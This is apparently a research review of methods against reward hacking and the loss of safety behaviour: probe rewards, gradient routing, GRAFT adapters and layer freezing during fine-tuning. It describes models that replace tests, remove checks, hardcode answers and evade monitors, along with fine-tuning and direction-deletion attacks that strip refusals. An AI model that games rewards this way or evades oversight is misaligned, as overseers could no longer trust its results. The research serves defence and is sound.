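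If the detector runs on a frozen copy of the original model, the reward becomes D(h_θ⁰(y)), which depends only on the text. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this design at the AI company Goodfire to reduce false claims by the language model Gemma-3-12B. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims in the model's answers. The model then chose whether to maintain, retract or correct each claim, and other probes, run on a frozen copy, rewarded good retractions and corrections. A second factor in the reward required the text to be readable and on topic. The probes were trained on verdicts from a stronger model with web search. Running them for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for the stronger model.

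The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, but 35 points of this came from inserting the model's retractions and corrections into the text as it was written, and 13 from the corrected claims themselves. The trained model on its own made 10% fewer false claims. Its answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not achieve this by saying less. After training, the reward probes selected equally good corrections whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model, so training had not noticeably distorted what they measure.

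A frozen copy does not protect against text that misleads the detector. Prasad and colleagues conclude that in their case learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probe, but they say this could change with more training. Their final evaluation used the stronger model that had labelled the probes' training data, so it would miss claims that fool both that model and the probes, although they checked samples by hand.

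The run_tests() environment has produced text of this kind. In a run where the model hacked despite the probe, its answers came to include more code comments, many of which misdescribed the code. In a run with the judge, answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge was often wrong. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* also reports models that hacked while their written reasoning described solving the problem.

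## Confining unwanted learning to parameters that can be deleted

When a monitor's verdict changes the reward, training favours the hacks that the monitor misses. Developers can instead use the verdict to choose which parameters learn from an answer. The model still learns the hack and earns the full reward for it, but in parameters that the developer deletes before release. Deng and colleagues use projection to aim to keep the hack out of the model altogether, while this approach only needs the hack to be confined to known parameters. Developers can confine hazardous knowledge in the same way.

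### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the general method, which is gradient masking with a mask that depends on the training example. If a layer produces activations a, the training code replaces them with

m ⊙ a + (1 − m) ⊙ stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The two terms add up to a, so the model's output stays the same. Only the neurons with m = 1 receive a gradient from that example.

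Knowledge can be removed this way by adding neurons to some layers, training the model so that text from the forget set mostly updates the new neurons, and then deleting them. The model is then briefly fine-tuned on the retain set to repair the damage. In one test, a small model was trained on children's stories, and the forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. After deletion and fine-tuning, the model's loss was 1.91 on these stories and 1.67 on the others, compared with 1.47 and 1.59 for an ordinary model. The model relearned forest stories almost as slowly as a model that had never seen any learned them, whereas retraining on a handful of stories undid unlearning with RMU.

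A developer who can label all of the forget set could leave it out of training. Routing is useful when the labels are incomplete, because it can also affect unlabelled examples. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that entry included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed. They call this effect absorption. They hypothesize that the labelled examples build useful features in the designated region, related examples then use those features, and the resulting gradients strengthen the region further.

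The measured benefit was small at first. With 60% of the forest stories labelled, the loss on such stories after retraining was 1.53, against 1.49 for a model trained without the labelled stories. Deletion could also do a lot of damage. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related words in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, and deleting the designated neurons raised the loss on general text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 on hazardous biology. After a short repair and retraining on two hazardous examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology, but within 0.03 of it on general text.

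Cloud and colleagues also tried routing in reinforcement learning, with an agent that walks to either a diamond or a ghost on a grid of 25 squares. The training code observed which one the agent reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which episodes these were. When the reward penalized observed visits to the ghost, the agent learned to go to the ghost whenever the ghost was closer and the episode was unobserved. With routing, the outcome of each observed episode instead determined which of two modules learned from it. After they switched off the ghost module, the agent reached the diamond 70% of the time in those same cases, although the code had observed only 4% of training episodes. Filtering the data required about five times as many labels to do equally well.

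### A backward mask and a forward mask

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking for the original training of a language model. They reserve one of the 32 attention heads in each layer and 64 of its feed-forward neurons for the unwanted knowledge. What happens in each training step depends on the label of the text:

| Text | Reserved parameters in the forward pass | Parameters that learn |
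|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Active | Reserved only |
| Confidently labelled as wanted | Set to zero | All others |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Active | All |

The backward mask, in the first row, keeps labelled knowledge out of all but the reserved parameters. The forward mask, in the second row, trains the rest of the model to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero.

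Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations. Shilov and colleagues instead calculate all gradients in the ordinary way and then mask those of the parameters, which avoids two problems. In a small example, an ordinary neuron has activation 2x, a reserved neuron has activation −x, and the output is their sum. If the gradient at the output is 1, the gradient that reaches x is 2 − 1 = 1. Blocking the gradient at the ordinary neuron's activation leaves −1, so any earlier parameters that are still learning move in the wrong direction. The block also fails to protect the ordinary neuron's outgoing weight, because that weight's gradient is the activation 2x times the gradient at the output and doesn't pass through the blocked point.

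To test how well this tolerates missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled and compared the model with ordinary models that had seen known amounts of Spanish. When 144 million tokens of Spanish, 20% of the total, were unlabelled, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. This is a leakage of 0.7%, compared with 100% for filtering, by definition. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest was still tiny. These figures may understate leakage, because deletion can push the probability of Spanish words so low that the loss exaggerates the forgetting, and Shilov and colleagues did not apply the correction here that they used elsewhere.

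They also varied the opposite error, in which the classifier labels English text as Spanish. Masking removed more Spanish than filtering did for most combinations of the two errors, but not when the classifier found all the Spanish. Masking also usually left the model slightly worse at English.

A more realistic test trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. One comparison model trained without the biology articles (the weak filter), and another trained without those or the articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science (the strict filter). The table expresses each model's loss as a compute penalty, meaning how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. The goal is a high penalty on biology and a low one on other subjects. The last column shows how many steps of fine-tuning on a mixture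 of biology and other text each model needed to reach an ordinary model's biology loss.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth science | Other subjects | Steps to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

The filtered models have negative penalties on other subjects because they used the compute saved by filtering to train on those subjects. Masking has a penalty of about 5% on the same subjects, but it removes more biology than the strict filter and keeps much more of the neighbouring subjects.

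The relearning test retrains the model on biology itself, so it measures how fast the model learns biology rather than whether hidden knowledge returns on questions it wasn't trained on. Filtered models provide a baseline for that speed. The masked model took as long to learn biology as a model that had seen hardly any, while the RMU model needed only 50 steps. When Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with filtered models that had an equally high loss on general text, it relearned faster than the weakly filtered one at first and at the same pace later, so some of the removal was probably superficial.

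A developer could also keep the complete model for vetted users and release the version without the reserved parameters. But with the settings in the table, the complete model was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%. Looser masks reduced this penalty to 30%, and deleting the reserved parameters then raised it to 88%. Deletion also cannot stop a user from supplying the missing information in a prompt.

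### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Selective gradient masking requires training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces REX, a method that starts from already trained models instead. REX uses mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In two of the three models tested, the router picks 8 of 256 experts.

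They first count how often the router picks each expert on hazardous and on general text, and calculate

Δᵢ = fᵢ(hazardous) − fᵢ(general)

where fᵢ is the frequency for expert i. They copy the eight experts with the largest difference in each layer and shrink the originals, by half in the example below. Then they continue training. Hazardous text can change only the copies and the router, and general text passes through the original experts alone. Two extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies and general tokens elsewhere. One of them is

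max(0, δ − (s − h))

where h is the router's highest score for any copy on a general token, s is the score an original expert needs to be chosen, and δ is a margin. The term disappears once every copy is at least δ below the threshold.

Deleting the copies removed only part of the knowledge. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score fell from 83.2% to 62.9%. Jin and colleagues then applied RMU to the remaining experts, which lowered the score to 32.4%. The table compares the combination with RMU alone, before and after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions.

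| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| The same, with copies reattached during fine-tuning and deleted again | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The last row applies to a developer who fine-tunes the complete model before releasing the reduced one. Someone who downloads the reduced model has no copies to reattach, so the third row better indicates what they could recover. A determined attacker may recover more than that row shows, because the fine-tuning data contained no life sciences.

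The effect depended on which experts were deleted. In another model, Intern-S2, Jin and colleagues deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts as a control. Accuracy on hazardous biology stayed at 78.9%, compared with 64.3% when they deleted the copies. But "relocation" may be a misleading word for what happened in the Qwen model, where the copies stayed fixed during training. The copies contained the knowledge from the start, and training only weakened it in the originals and redirected the router.

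### GRAFT: routing hacks into an adapter

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, apply routing to reward hacking in language models. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two small adapters to each layer, a retain adapter R and a forget adapter F. The feed-forward part of a layer then computes

MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)

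where each g is a small feed-forward network whose output starts at zero. Training repeats the following steps:

1. With both adapters active, the model answers prompts in the target environment, which contains a loophole. Every answer earns its usual reward, including hacks.
2. A monitor flags the hacks that it can detect.
3. Unflagged answers update both adapters. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
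4. With only the retain adapter active, the model answers prompts in an anchor environment, ideally one without loopholes. These answers update only the retain adapter.

After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. Only the anchor steps train the retain adapter to work alone, and the forward mask of Shilov and colleagues serves the same purpose.

Step 3 doubles the update strength so that flagging an answer doesn't indirectly penalize it. A flagged answer updates one adapter instead of two, so at normal strength the model would learn flagged hacks about half as fast as unflagged ones, and training would again favour hacks that the monitor misses.

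Ward and colleagues also change the average that GRPO subtracts from each reward. Suppose a flagged hack and an honest solution each earn 1, and two failures earn 0. The ordinary average is 0.5, so the three unflagged answers would get 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 before scaling. Their sum is negative, so the retain adapter would mostly learn to make its own answers less likely. GRAFT averages only the unflagged rewards, which gives 1/3 here, and the three values add up to zero.

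Adam needs a correction, as it did for projection. Suppose that every answer contributes a gradient of 1 to each adapter and the monitor flags 80% of answers. Routing changes the average gradient to 0.2 for the retain adapter and to 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.8 for the forget adapter. Adam's rescaling would make both adapters take steps of the same length despite this difference. Ward and colleagues instead rescale by the gradient's size without routing, which is 1 here, so the steps keep their intended lengths of 0.2 and 1.8.

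They chose feed-forward adapters because LoRA adapters separated the behaviours less well. When two LoRA adapters act on the same matrix, their changes add together. If each could represent any change to the matrix, every unflagged answer would give both the same gradient, so both would learn the same things from it.

### What happened in Countdown-Code

The main experiment uses Countdown-Code, an environment based on an arithmetic game. The model receives a few numbers and a target, and has to combine the numbers into an expression that equals the target, using each number once. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test, and earns the reward if its solution passes its own version of the test. There are three ways to cheat:

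- replace the test with one that always passes
- remove the check that each number appears exactly once
- change the problem to an easier one

The monitor detects only the first.

Ward and colleagues started from a Qwen3-8B model that hacked in 4.7% of its answers after preparatory training. When they trained it further without intervention, it learned to replace the test in most of its answers, and in two of three runs its ability to solve honest problems collapsed.

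A reward penalty on flagged answers ended that hack, but the model then removed the constraint check in about 26% of its answers. Penalties of other sizes gave similar results. The developer would not see the new hack, since the reward is high and the monitor flags nothing. A developer who used reward and monitor flags to pick the best model outside the GRAFT runs would choose one that hacks in 28% of its answers.

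With GRAFT, the complete model replaced the test in up to 38% of its answers. Deleting the forget adapter reduced hacking of all kinds to 1.6%, below the starting rate. Ward and colleagues measured honest ability on a version of the game in which cheating is impossible. They report an improvement of about 16 percentage points over the starting model, but their detailed figures, 79.2% and 60.2%, imply 19.

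The most informative comparison is with a version of GRAFT without routing, in which every answer updates both adapters and the developer still deletes one. This version solved as many honest problems as GRAFT with routing but hacked in about 22% of its answers, so deletion alone does not explain the result. GRAFT's learning rate was also a third of that in the penalty runs, which might by itself slow the discovery of hacks, but the runs without routing used the same low rate and still hacked.

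Another baseline was inoculation prompting, in which the prompt tells or allows the model to cheat during training and the developer removes that instruction afterwards. The instruction already makes cheating likely, so training should do less to change how the model behaves without it. In this experiment, inoculation prompting reduced hacking without eliminating it, and the model solved fewer honest problems than with GRAFT. The same was true of preventative steering, which adds a direction to the activations during training instead of a sentence to the prompt. But when Ward and colleagues made cheating possible on only half the prompts, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both measures. Inoculation prompting would be the simpler choice in such cases because it needs no monitor during training and no extra parameters.

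The forget adapter learned something broader than the one hack that the monitor flagged. On programming problems in a similar format, the complete model hacked in 39.6% of its answers, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. It mostly hardcoded the expected answers, a hack it could not have learned in Countdown-Code. Deleting the adapter reduced the rate to 9.9%. This transfer depended on the format. In four of five versions whose prompts differed more, the complete model hacked about as often as the starting model, and deleting the adapter lowered its performance by 3 to 7 points.

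### Six toy environments and a larger model

Ward and colleagues also trained a model with 135 million parameters in six simpler environments. In one, the model answers questions about objects and earns extra reward for using words such as "actually" and "indeed" when the question is about colour. The monitor detects "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but misses "indeed". A model trained with a penalty learned to give answers such as that a banana is indeed yellow. Leaving flagged answers out of training had a similar effect. Across the six environments, both methods almost entirely replaced detectable hacks with undetectable ones. GRAFT models used both kinds before deletion, but afterwards they hacked less than models trained with any other method and still did better than the original model at the intended tasks.

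In these environments, the anchor steps used the same prompts as the rest of training, with a penalty on flagged answers. The retain adapter therefore received some pressure to evade the monitor, but from only one answer in five. When the monitor missed some of the hacks it could normally detect, GRAFT still led to less hacking than a penalty, often even when the monitor caught only a tenth of them. Performance on the intended task was often worse with GRAFT than with a penalty.

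The largest experiment used supervised learning to train Qwen3-32B on records of stronger models doing programming tasks. Half of the records contained hacks. Ward and colleagues labelled a random fifth of the hacks, so about 44% of the unlabelled records, which updated both adapters, contained hacks. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated. The original model and a model trained only on the clean records each cheated on roughly 30% of tasks, and GRAFT without routing cheated on about 80%.

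The model did more than fail to learn the hacks, since it cheated less than one that had never seen them. Perhaps the retain adapter had learned to counteract the forget adapter on honest records, and this correction remained after the forget adapter was deleted. Ward and colleagues point out that ignoring an instruction to cheat may not be desirable. Without that instruction, the advantage mostly disappeared. Nearly every method hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and GRAFT without routing solved more of them correctly. Each method was trained only once, and labels missing at random are easier to cope with than a monitor that always misses the same kind of hack.

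### Why unflagged hacks might stay out of the retain adapter

Deleting one of the adapters also removes unflagged hacks, even though these hacks earn the full reward and update both adapters. Ward and colleagues propose three explanations.

Flagged hacks may keep the model from exploring other hacks. If the complete model already earns the full reward by replacing the test, it gains nothing more by removing the constraint check, so training is unlikely to make that hack common. This fits Countdown-Code, where undetectable hacks never became common during training. It cannot explain the supervised experiment, where the records were fixed in advance, or the toy environments in which the model kept producing undetectable hacks throughout.

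Another possibility is that the forget adapter inoculates the retain adapter, much as a prompt would. The loss depends on both adapters together, so if the forget adapter already makes an unflagged hack likely, training on that hack changes the retain adapter little. The gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability, so it falls from 0.95 at p = 0.05 to 0.1 at p = 0.9. In Ward and colleagues' supervised experiment, GRAFT did better than training an adapter on the labelled hacks first and freezing it while the retain adapter learned. This suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter is not the whole explanation, but an adapter that keeps learning alongside the retain adapter could still inoculate it more effectively.

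The remaining explanation is absorption, in which the forget adapter absorbs the unflagged hacks. Shilov and colleagues found some support for this in their bilingual model. When no masks were applied, Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved parameters than in the others. But the other parameters received gradients of similar size from both languages, so gradient size does not explain why so little Spanish leaked into them. In the toy environments of Ward and colleagues, gradient sizes did not clearly separate the two adapters.

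The explanations have different practical implications. If the protection comes mostly from preempted exploration, it may depend on the flagged hack being at least as easy and rewarding as the unflagged ones.

### Where deletion falls short

GRAFT fails when what the forget adapter learns from flagged hacks does not extend to unflagged ones. In a toy environment about addition, the monitor originally detected "indeed" and missed the other three words. When Ward and colleagues made it detect those three and miss "indeed", the model hacked about 60% of the time even after deletion. The same kind of reversal did little harm in two other environments, where, they say, the monitor still flagged a substantial share of the hacks. A developer could not easily tell these cases apart, because the remaining hacks are the ones the monitor misses.

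Deletion can also remove useful skills. Honest answers update both adapters, so part of what the model learns from them may end up in the forget adapter. Sometimes the model gives no honest answers to learn from. In a version of a sorting task where copying the unsorted list earned a reward, the complete model copied on every prompt and never practised sorting. A reward penalty did slightly better there because it reduced the reward for copying.

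Leaving out the anchors made no significant difference in Countdown-Code, but in the toy environments it reduced performance on the intended task to almost zero in two cases and to below the original model's in a third. Environments known to be free of loopholes may be hard to find, and where they exist, training on them alone is a strong alternative to GRAFT. On the programming problems mentioned above, a model trained only in the anchor environment, which also consisted of programming problems, hacked no more than the starting model and outperformed GRAFT. In Countdown-Code, training on anchors alone improved the model only slightly.

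Ward and colleagues selected environments in which penalties lead to undetected hacks, so their results do not show how common that problem is. Their reinforcement learning monitors were also simple rules rather than language models. They suggest that a developer with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing.

### Routing without labels

All these methods require labels for at least part of the unwanted behaviour. A small independent experiment with Qwen3-4B in the run_tests() environment tried to avoid this labelling. The experimenter calculated a hacking direction from about 20 pairs of hacking and honest solutions, and used it to route each gradient. Hacking fell to zero after deletion, but it also did so when the direction was calculated from texts about vampires and werewolves. To save time, the experimenter had added ready-made hacks to each batch, and almost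 any direction could distinguish these from the model's own answers.

When the model wrote all the answers itself, no direction found without labels was a good detector. The best scored below 0.5 on a 0-to-1 measure that gives most weight to avoiding false alarms, while a direction fitted to the true labels scored 0.69.

The experimenter then dropped routing and used the direction only to set the starting weights of two adapters, one toward hacking and the other away from it. Training on each answer updated both adapters. The trained model hacked 52.9% of the time, and deleting the adapter that had started closer to hacking reduced this to 19.5%, a drop of about 63%. With the starting directions reversed, the model hacked 22% of the time after deletion and solved 15% of the problems, compared with 17% solved with the original directions. These differences are small for a test on 32 prompts,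 so much of the 63% drop may come from deleting either half of what the model had learned.

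## Keeping refusals through fine-tuning by freezing layers or neurons

Companies that offer language models often let customers fine-tune them on their own data. The provider wants the tuned model to learn the customer's task and still refuse harmful requests as the original did. But the customer's examples usually contain no refusals, so the loss doesn't reward keeping them. If a few examples comply with harmful requests, whether by accident or deliberately, the optimizer can easily fit them by making the model more compliant in general. Even harmless examples can weaken refusals.

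The provider controls the training run, so it can freeze any part of the model without knowing what is in the data. Someone who has downloaded the weights, however, can unfreeze them. If refusals depend on a small part of the model, freezing that part looks like an obvious way to preserve them.

### Safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) proposed the most direct version of this approach in *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models*. At each layer, they compared the similarity of a model's activations for pairs of ordinary prompts and for pairs of one ordinary and one malicious prompt. The two kinds of pair are equally similar in the early layers, but the mixed pairs quickly become less similar in the middle layers, which suggests that the model has begun to distinguish malicious requests. To find the exact boundaries, they scaled the weights of candidate layers up or down and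 measured how often the model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous. According to *Surgery* (2026), which reviews such methods, this procedure identified layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, both of which have 32 layers.

Their training method, safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), sets the gradients of these layers to zero. The conference version of the paper, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, reports that SPPFT preserves refusals much better than full fine-tuning and needs less computation. But those tests used ordinary instructions and backdoor data, which teach a model to react to a trigger, and did not include deliberate attempts to remove the refusals.

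Other researchers disagree about how well defined such regions are. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found the same divergence in the middle layers, and *Surgery* concludes that localization studies largely agree on the early and middle layers. But Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, could not reproduce the layer boundaries in any of four models. They also ran three methods that select single weights, neurons or adapter weights, each on ten different sets of harmful prompts. They scored overlap as the number of components selected in all ten runs divided by the number selected in at least one. Scores were mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, with a low of 0.01. When they left out components that also matter for ordinary requests, one neuron-level method's score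 fell from 0.62 to 0.16.

That score is stricter than it looks because it compares ten regions at once. If all ten shared 80% of their components and the other 20% of each were unique to it, the score would be only 0.29. The regions can therefore share a sizeable core and still score low, though not as low as 0.01. Even if a region were stable, freezing it would preserve refusals only if training couldn't work around it.

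### Frozen neurons and alternative pathways

The first clear evidence against freezing came from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored every weight W in Llama-2-7B-Chat by

|W × ∂L/∂W|

averaged over harmful requests paired with refusals, where L is the loss on the refusal. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. They calculated the same score for ordinary requests and kept the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for general ability. Deleting these weights, less than 3% of the total, made the model comply with nearly all harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before.

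So the weights they had found were necessary for refusing. Wei and colleagues then froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the rest on harmless instructions. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse after this fine-tuning.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
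| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that freezing helped only when they fine-tuned on ten examples and froze more than half of the neurons, by which they mean single weights. Even that benefit may depend little on which weights they froze, since they did not test freezing the same number of random weights. To explain the failure, they cite an earlier hypothesis that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism without removing it. The mechanism would be easy to bypass because it occupies so few weights.

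Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, went looking for these pathways. They had found that 100 harmful examples in one language weakened refusals in other languages too, which suggested that the damage falls on shared parameters. To find those, they replaced the weight in Wei and colleagues' score with its change during fine-tuning:

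|(θ_tuned − θ_original) × ∂L/∂θ|

Here L is the loss on harmful answers. They selected the top 20% of weights for each of several languages and took the weights common to all of them. In the language model Qwen-2-7B, fine-tuned on English examples, the common weights made up 46% of each selection, or about 9% of all the model's weights. They froze these weights, repeated the fine-tuning, and searched again.

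The new selection could not have overlapped with the frozen weights, because a frozen weight does not change and therefore scores zero. A better test was to copy only the newly selected weights into the original model. This raised the share of harmful English requests that it answered harmfully from 0% to 30.5%, compared with 31.7% for the first selection. In Arabic, the share was 17.5% with the new selection and 23.8% with the first. Different weights could therefore do similar damage. But 91% of the weights had remained trainable, so the experiment did not show whether a much larger freeze, in a better chosen place, would preserve refusals.

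### Finding where refusals can be restored

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ran that larger test on six chat models from four families. Unrestricted fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples reduced the refusal rate from above 90% to at most 6% in all six.

The damaged models' activations still differed between harmful and harmless prompts. A probe trained on the original model's activations and applied unchanged to the damaged models' separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Little of this separation comes from safety training, since it was almost as strong in models that had never learned to refuse. These results weaken the reasoning behind SPPFT, which freezes the layers where a model starts to distinguish malicious requests, because fine-tuning can leave that distinction largely intact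 and still stop the model from refusing.

To find where refusing breaks down, Lee and colleagues ran the original and damaged models on the same text. At one layer, they replaced all of the damaged model's activations with the original's, both for the prompt and for each new word, then let the damaged model's remaining layers run as usual. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92–96% of harmful requests before the damage. With activations replaced at layer 12, the damaged model refused at most 5%, but with activations replaced at layer 15, it refused 77–91%. They call the first tested layer that reaches half of the best possible recovery the transition depth.

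The activations restore refusals only if they come from a harmful prompt. When the researchers used the original model's activations on a harmless prompt, refusals stayed at or below 10% at every layer. Activations from a different harmful prompt restored about half of the refusals at the middle layers.

### Freezing everything up to that depth

To test whether the damage lies in the layers up to the transition depth, Lee and colleagues froze all of them and repeated the fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B they froze layers 0 to 17, because earlier training runs had suggested a boundary slightly later than the transition depth. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network.

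They measured how often the model refused explicitly in fluent text and how often another model, Llama-Guard, rated its answer unsafe. The ranges below cover three training runs, each with 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusals before | Refusals with freeze | Unsafe, no freeze | Unsafe with freeze | Unsafe, matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
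| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

Explicit refusals disappeared in every model, with or without the freeze. The freeze made the answers less harmful and the control mostly did not, so the location of the frozen layers mattered. With the freeze, 30% of answers contained no refusal but were still rated safe, compared with 7% without it. Two thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning. Typically the model repeated the request and then remarked that it was illegal or unkind. An evaluation has to count both refusals and unsafe answers to show that the freeze reduced harm without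 preserving refusals.

These experiments used low-rank adapters on the attention matrices. Lee and colleagues repeated the Llama test with full fine-tuning and gradient masking, as in SPPFT, and refusals again ended at 0–1%. They also froze the layers that Li, Yao and colleagues had published for four models. Refusals fell from above 92% to between 0% and 19%, and in none of the four models could they distinguish the effect of freezing the published layers from that of freezing an equally wide band elsewhere. These findings limit how much protection SPPFT can be expected to give, but they do not contradict its original results, which came from data without harmful answers.

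### Where the damage moved

In Llama-3.1-8B, the freeze moved the transition depth from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. Some shift was unavoidable because frozen layers compute the same activations in both models. Overwriting those activations changes nothing, so recovery can begin only above the frozen layers. But layers 18 to 24 were free to change, and restoring the original activations at layer 24 still brought back almost no refusals. The changes that stopped the model from refusing must therefore have taken effect in later layers.

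When only layers 0 to 5 were frozen, the transition stayed at layer 15, since training could still use its original route. When layers 0 to 23 were frozen, it moved to layer 29 or 30. As more layers were frozen, the total length of the weight update fell to 55% of its unrestricted value, but the average update to each trainable matrix grew to 157% of its unrestricted value.

Lee and colleagues also copied activations in the other direction, into the original model from the one trained with layers 0 to 17 frozen. At layer 28, this reduced refusals from 93–95% to zero, while copying activations from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left refusals at 78–85%. This is good evidence of displacement in Llama-3.1-8B. In the other five models, the new transition was only two to nine layers above the boundary. In Yi-1.5-9B, it moved from layers 36–40 to layer 43, with the boundary at 39, so it's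 hard to say how much of that shift went beyond what freezing made unavoidable.

Freezing much more of the model also failed in most of the models. With only the final layer trainable, refusals fell to 13% or less in four of them, although their answers were often less harmful. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, rarely refused but gave unsafe answers at most 3% of the time. The two OLMo models did better. With one trainable layer, OLMo-2-13B refused at least 90% of harmful requests and gave no unsafe answers.

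Changing the early layers was more dangerous than changing the late ones. When only the first four layers could change, refusals fell to between 0% and 32% in all six models, and 50–95% of answers were unsafe. SPPFT freezes only middle layers, so it still allows the early layers to change.

### Why restoring a behaviour differs from defending it

A model with two numbers shows how patching can succeed at a place where freezing fails. Let the early layers produce a signal a, which indicates that a request is harmful, and let the later layers multiply it by b. The tendency to refuse is

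r = a × b

with a = 2 and b = 4 at the start, so r = 8. Harmful fine-tuning lowers r by gradient descent. The gradient for a is b, and the gradient for b is a, so a falls faster. In small steps b² − a² stays at 12, which means that when a reaches 0, b is still √12, or about 3.46. Now restore a to its original 2. The tendency to refuse returns to 2 × 3.46 ≈ 6.9, which is 87% of what it was. Judging by this test, nearly all the damage was in a.

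But if the provider freezes a at 2 and training starts again, b falls from 4 to 0 and the model stops refusing. Restoring a has no effect this time, because a never changed.

Patching tests whether the later layers can still produce refusals after one particular training run. A defender needs to know whether training could make those layers unable to, and the first run provides no evidence on that because it had an easier way to suppress refusals. Interfering late in these networks is also not hard. Lee and colleagues eliminated refusals in the four original models they examined this way by deleting a single direction from the activations of the final layer alone.

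Freezing does slow the change in this example. Unrestricted training brings r to zero in about 0.55 units of time (steps multiplied by learning rate), but when a is frozen it takes 2 units, about 3.6 times as long. That ratio doesn't carry over to real training, which usually involves Adam and many more parameters, but the delay can still matter when there is little harmful data to learn from.

### How much harmful data a freeze can withstand

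Freezing did work against small amounts of harmful data. The table shows each model's refusals after training on purely harmful data, in an amount that removed most refusals without freezing. OLMo-2-13B is omitted because it kept its refusals at such small amounts even without freezing.

| Model | Harmful examples | No freeze | Freeze | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
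| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the freeze still worked with ten harmful examples but not with 25. The location of the frozen layers clearly mattered in the first two models. In Yi-1.5-9B, the control did almost as well, so the benefit there may come simply from training fewer layers.

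A provider is more likely to receive a mostly legitimate dataset that includes some harmful examples. Lee and colleagues simulated this on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 examples. When 5% were harmful, the model still refused 74–92% of harmful requests with the freeze, compared with 0–10% without it and 2–6% with the control. With the freeze, the model also learned most of the legitimate task. Its loss on held-out answers fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, while unrestricted training reached 1.44 to 1.53. When 15% were harmful, the model refused only 8–14% of harmful requests despite the freeze, and at 35% it refused almost none.

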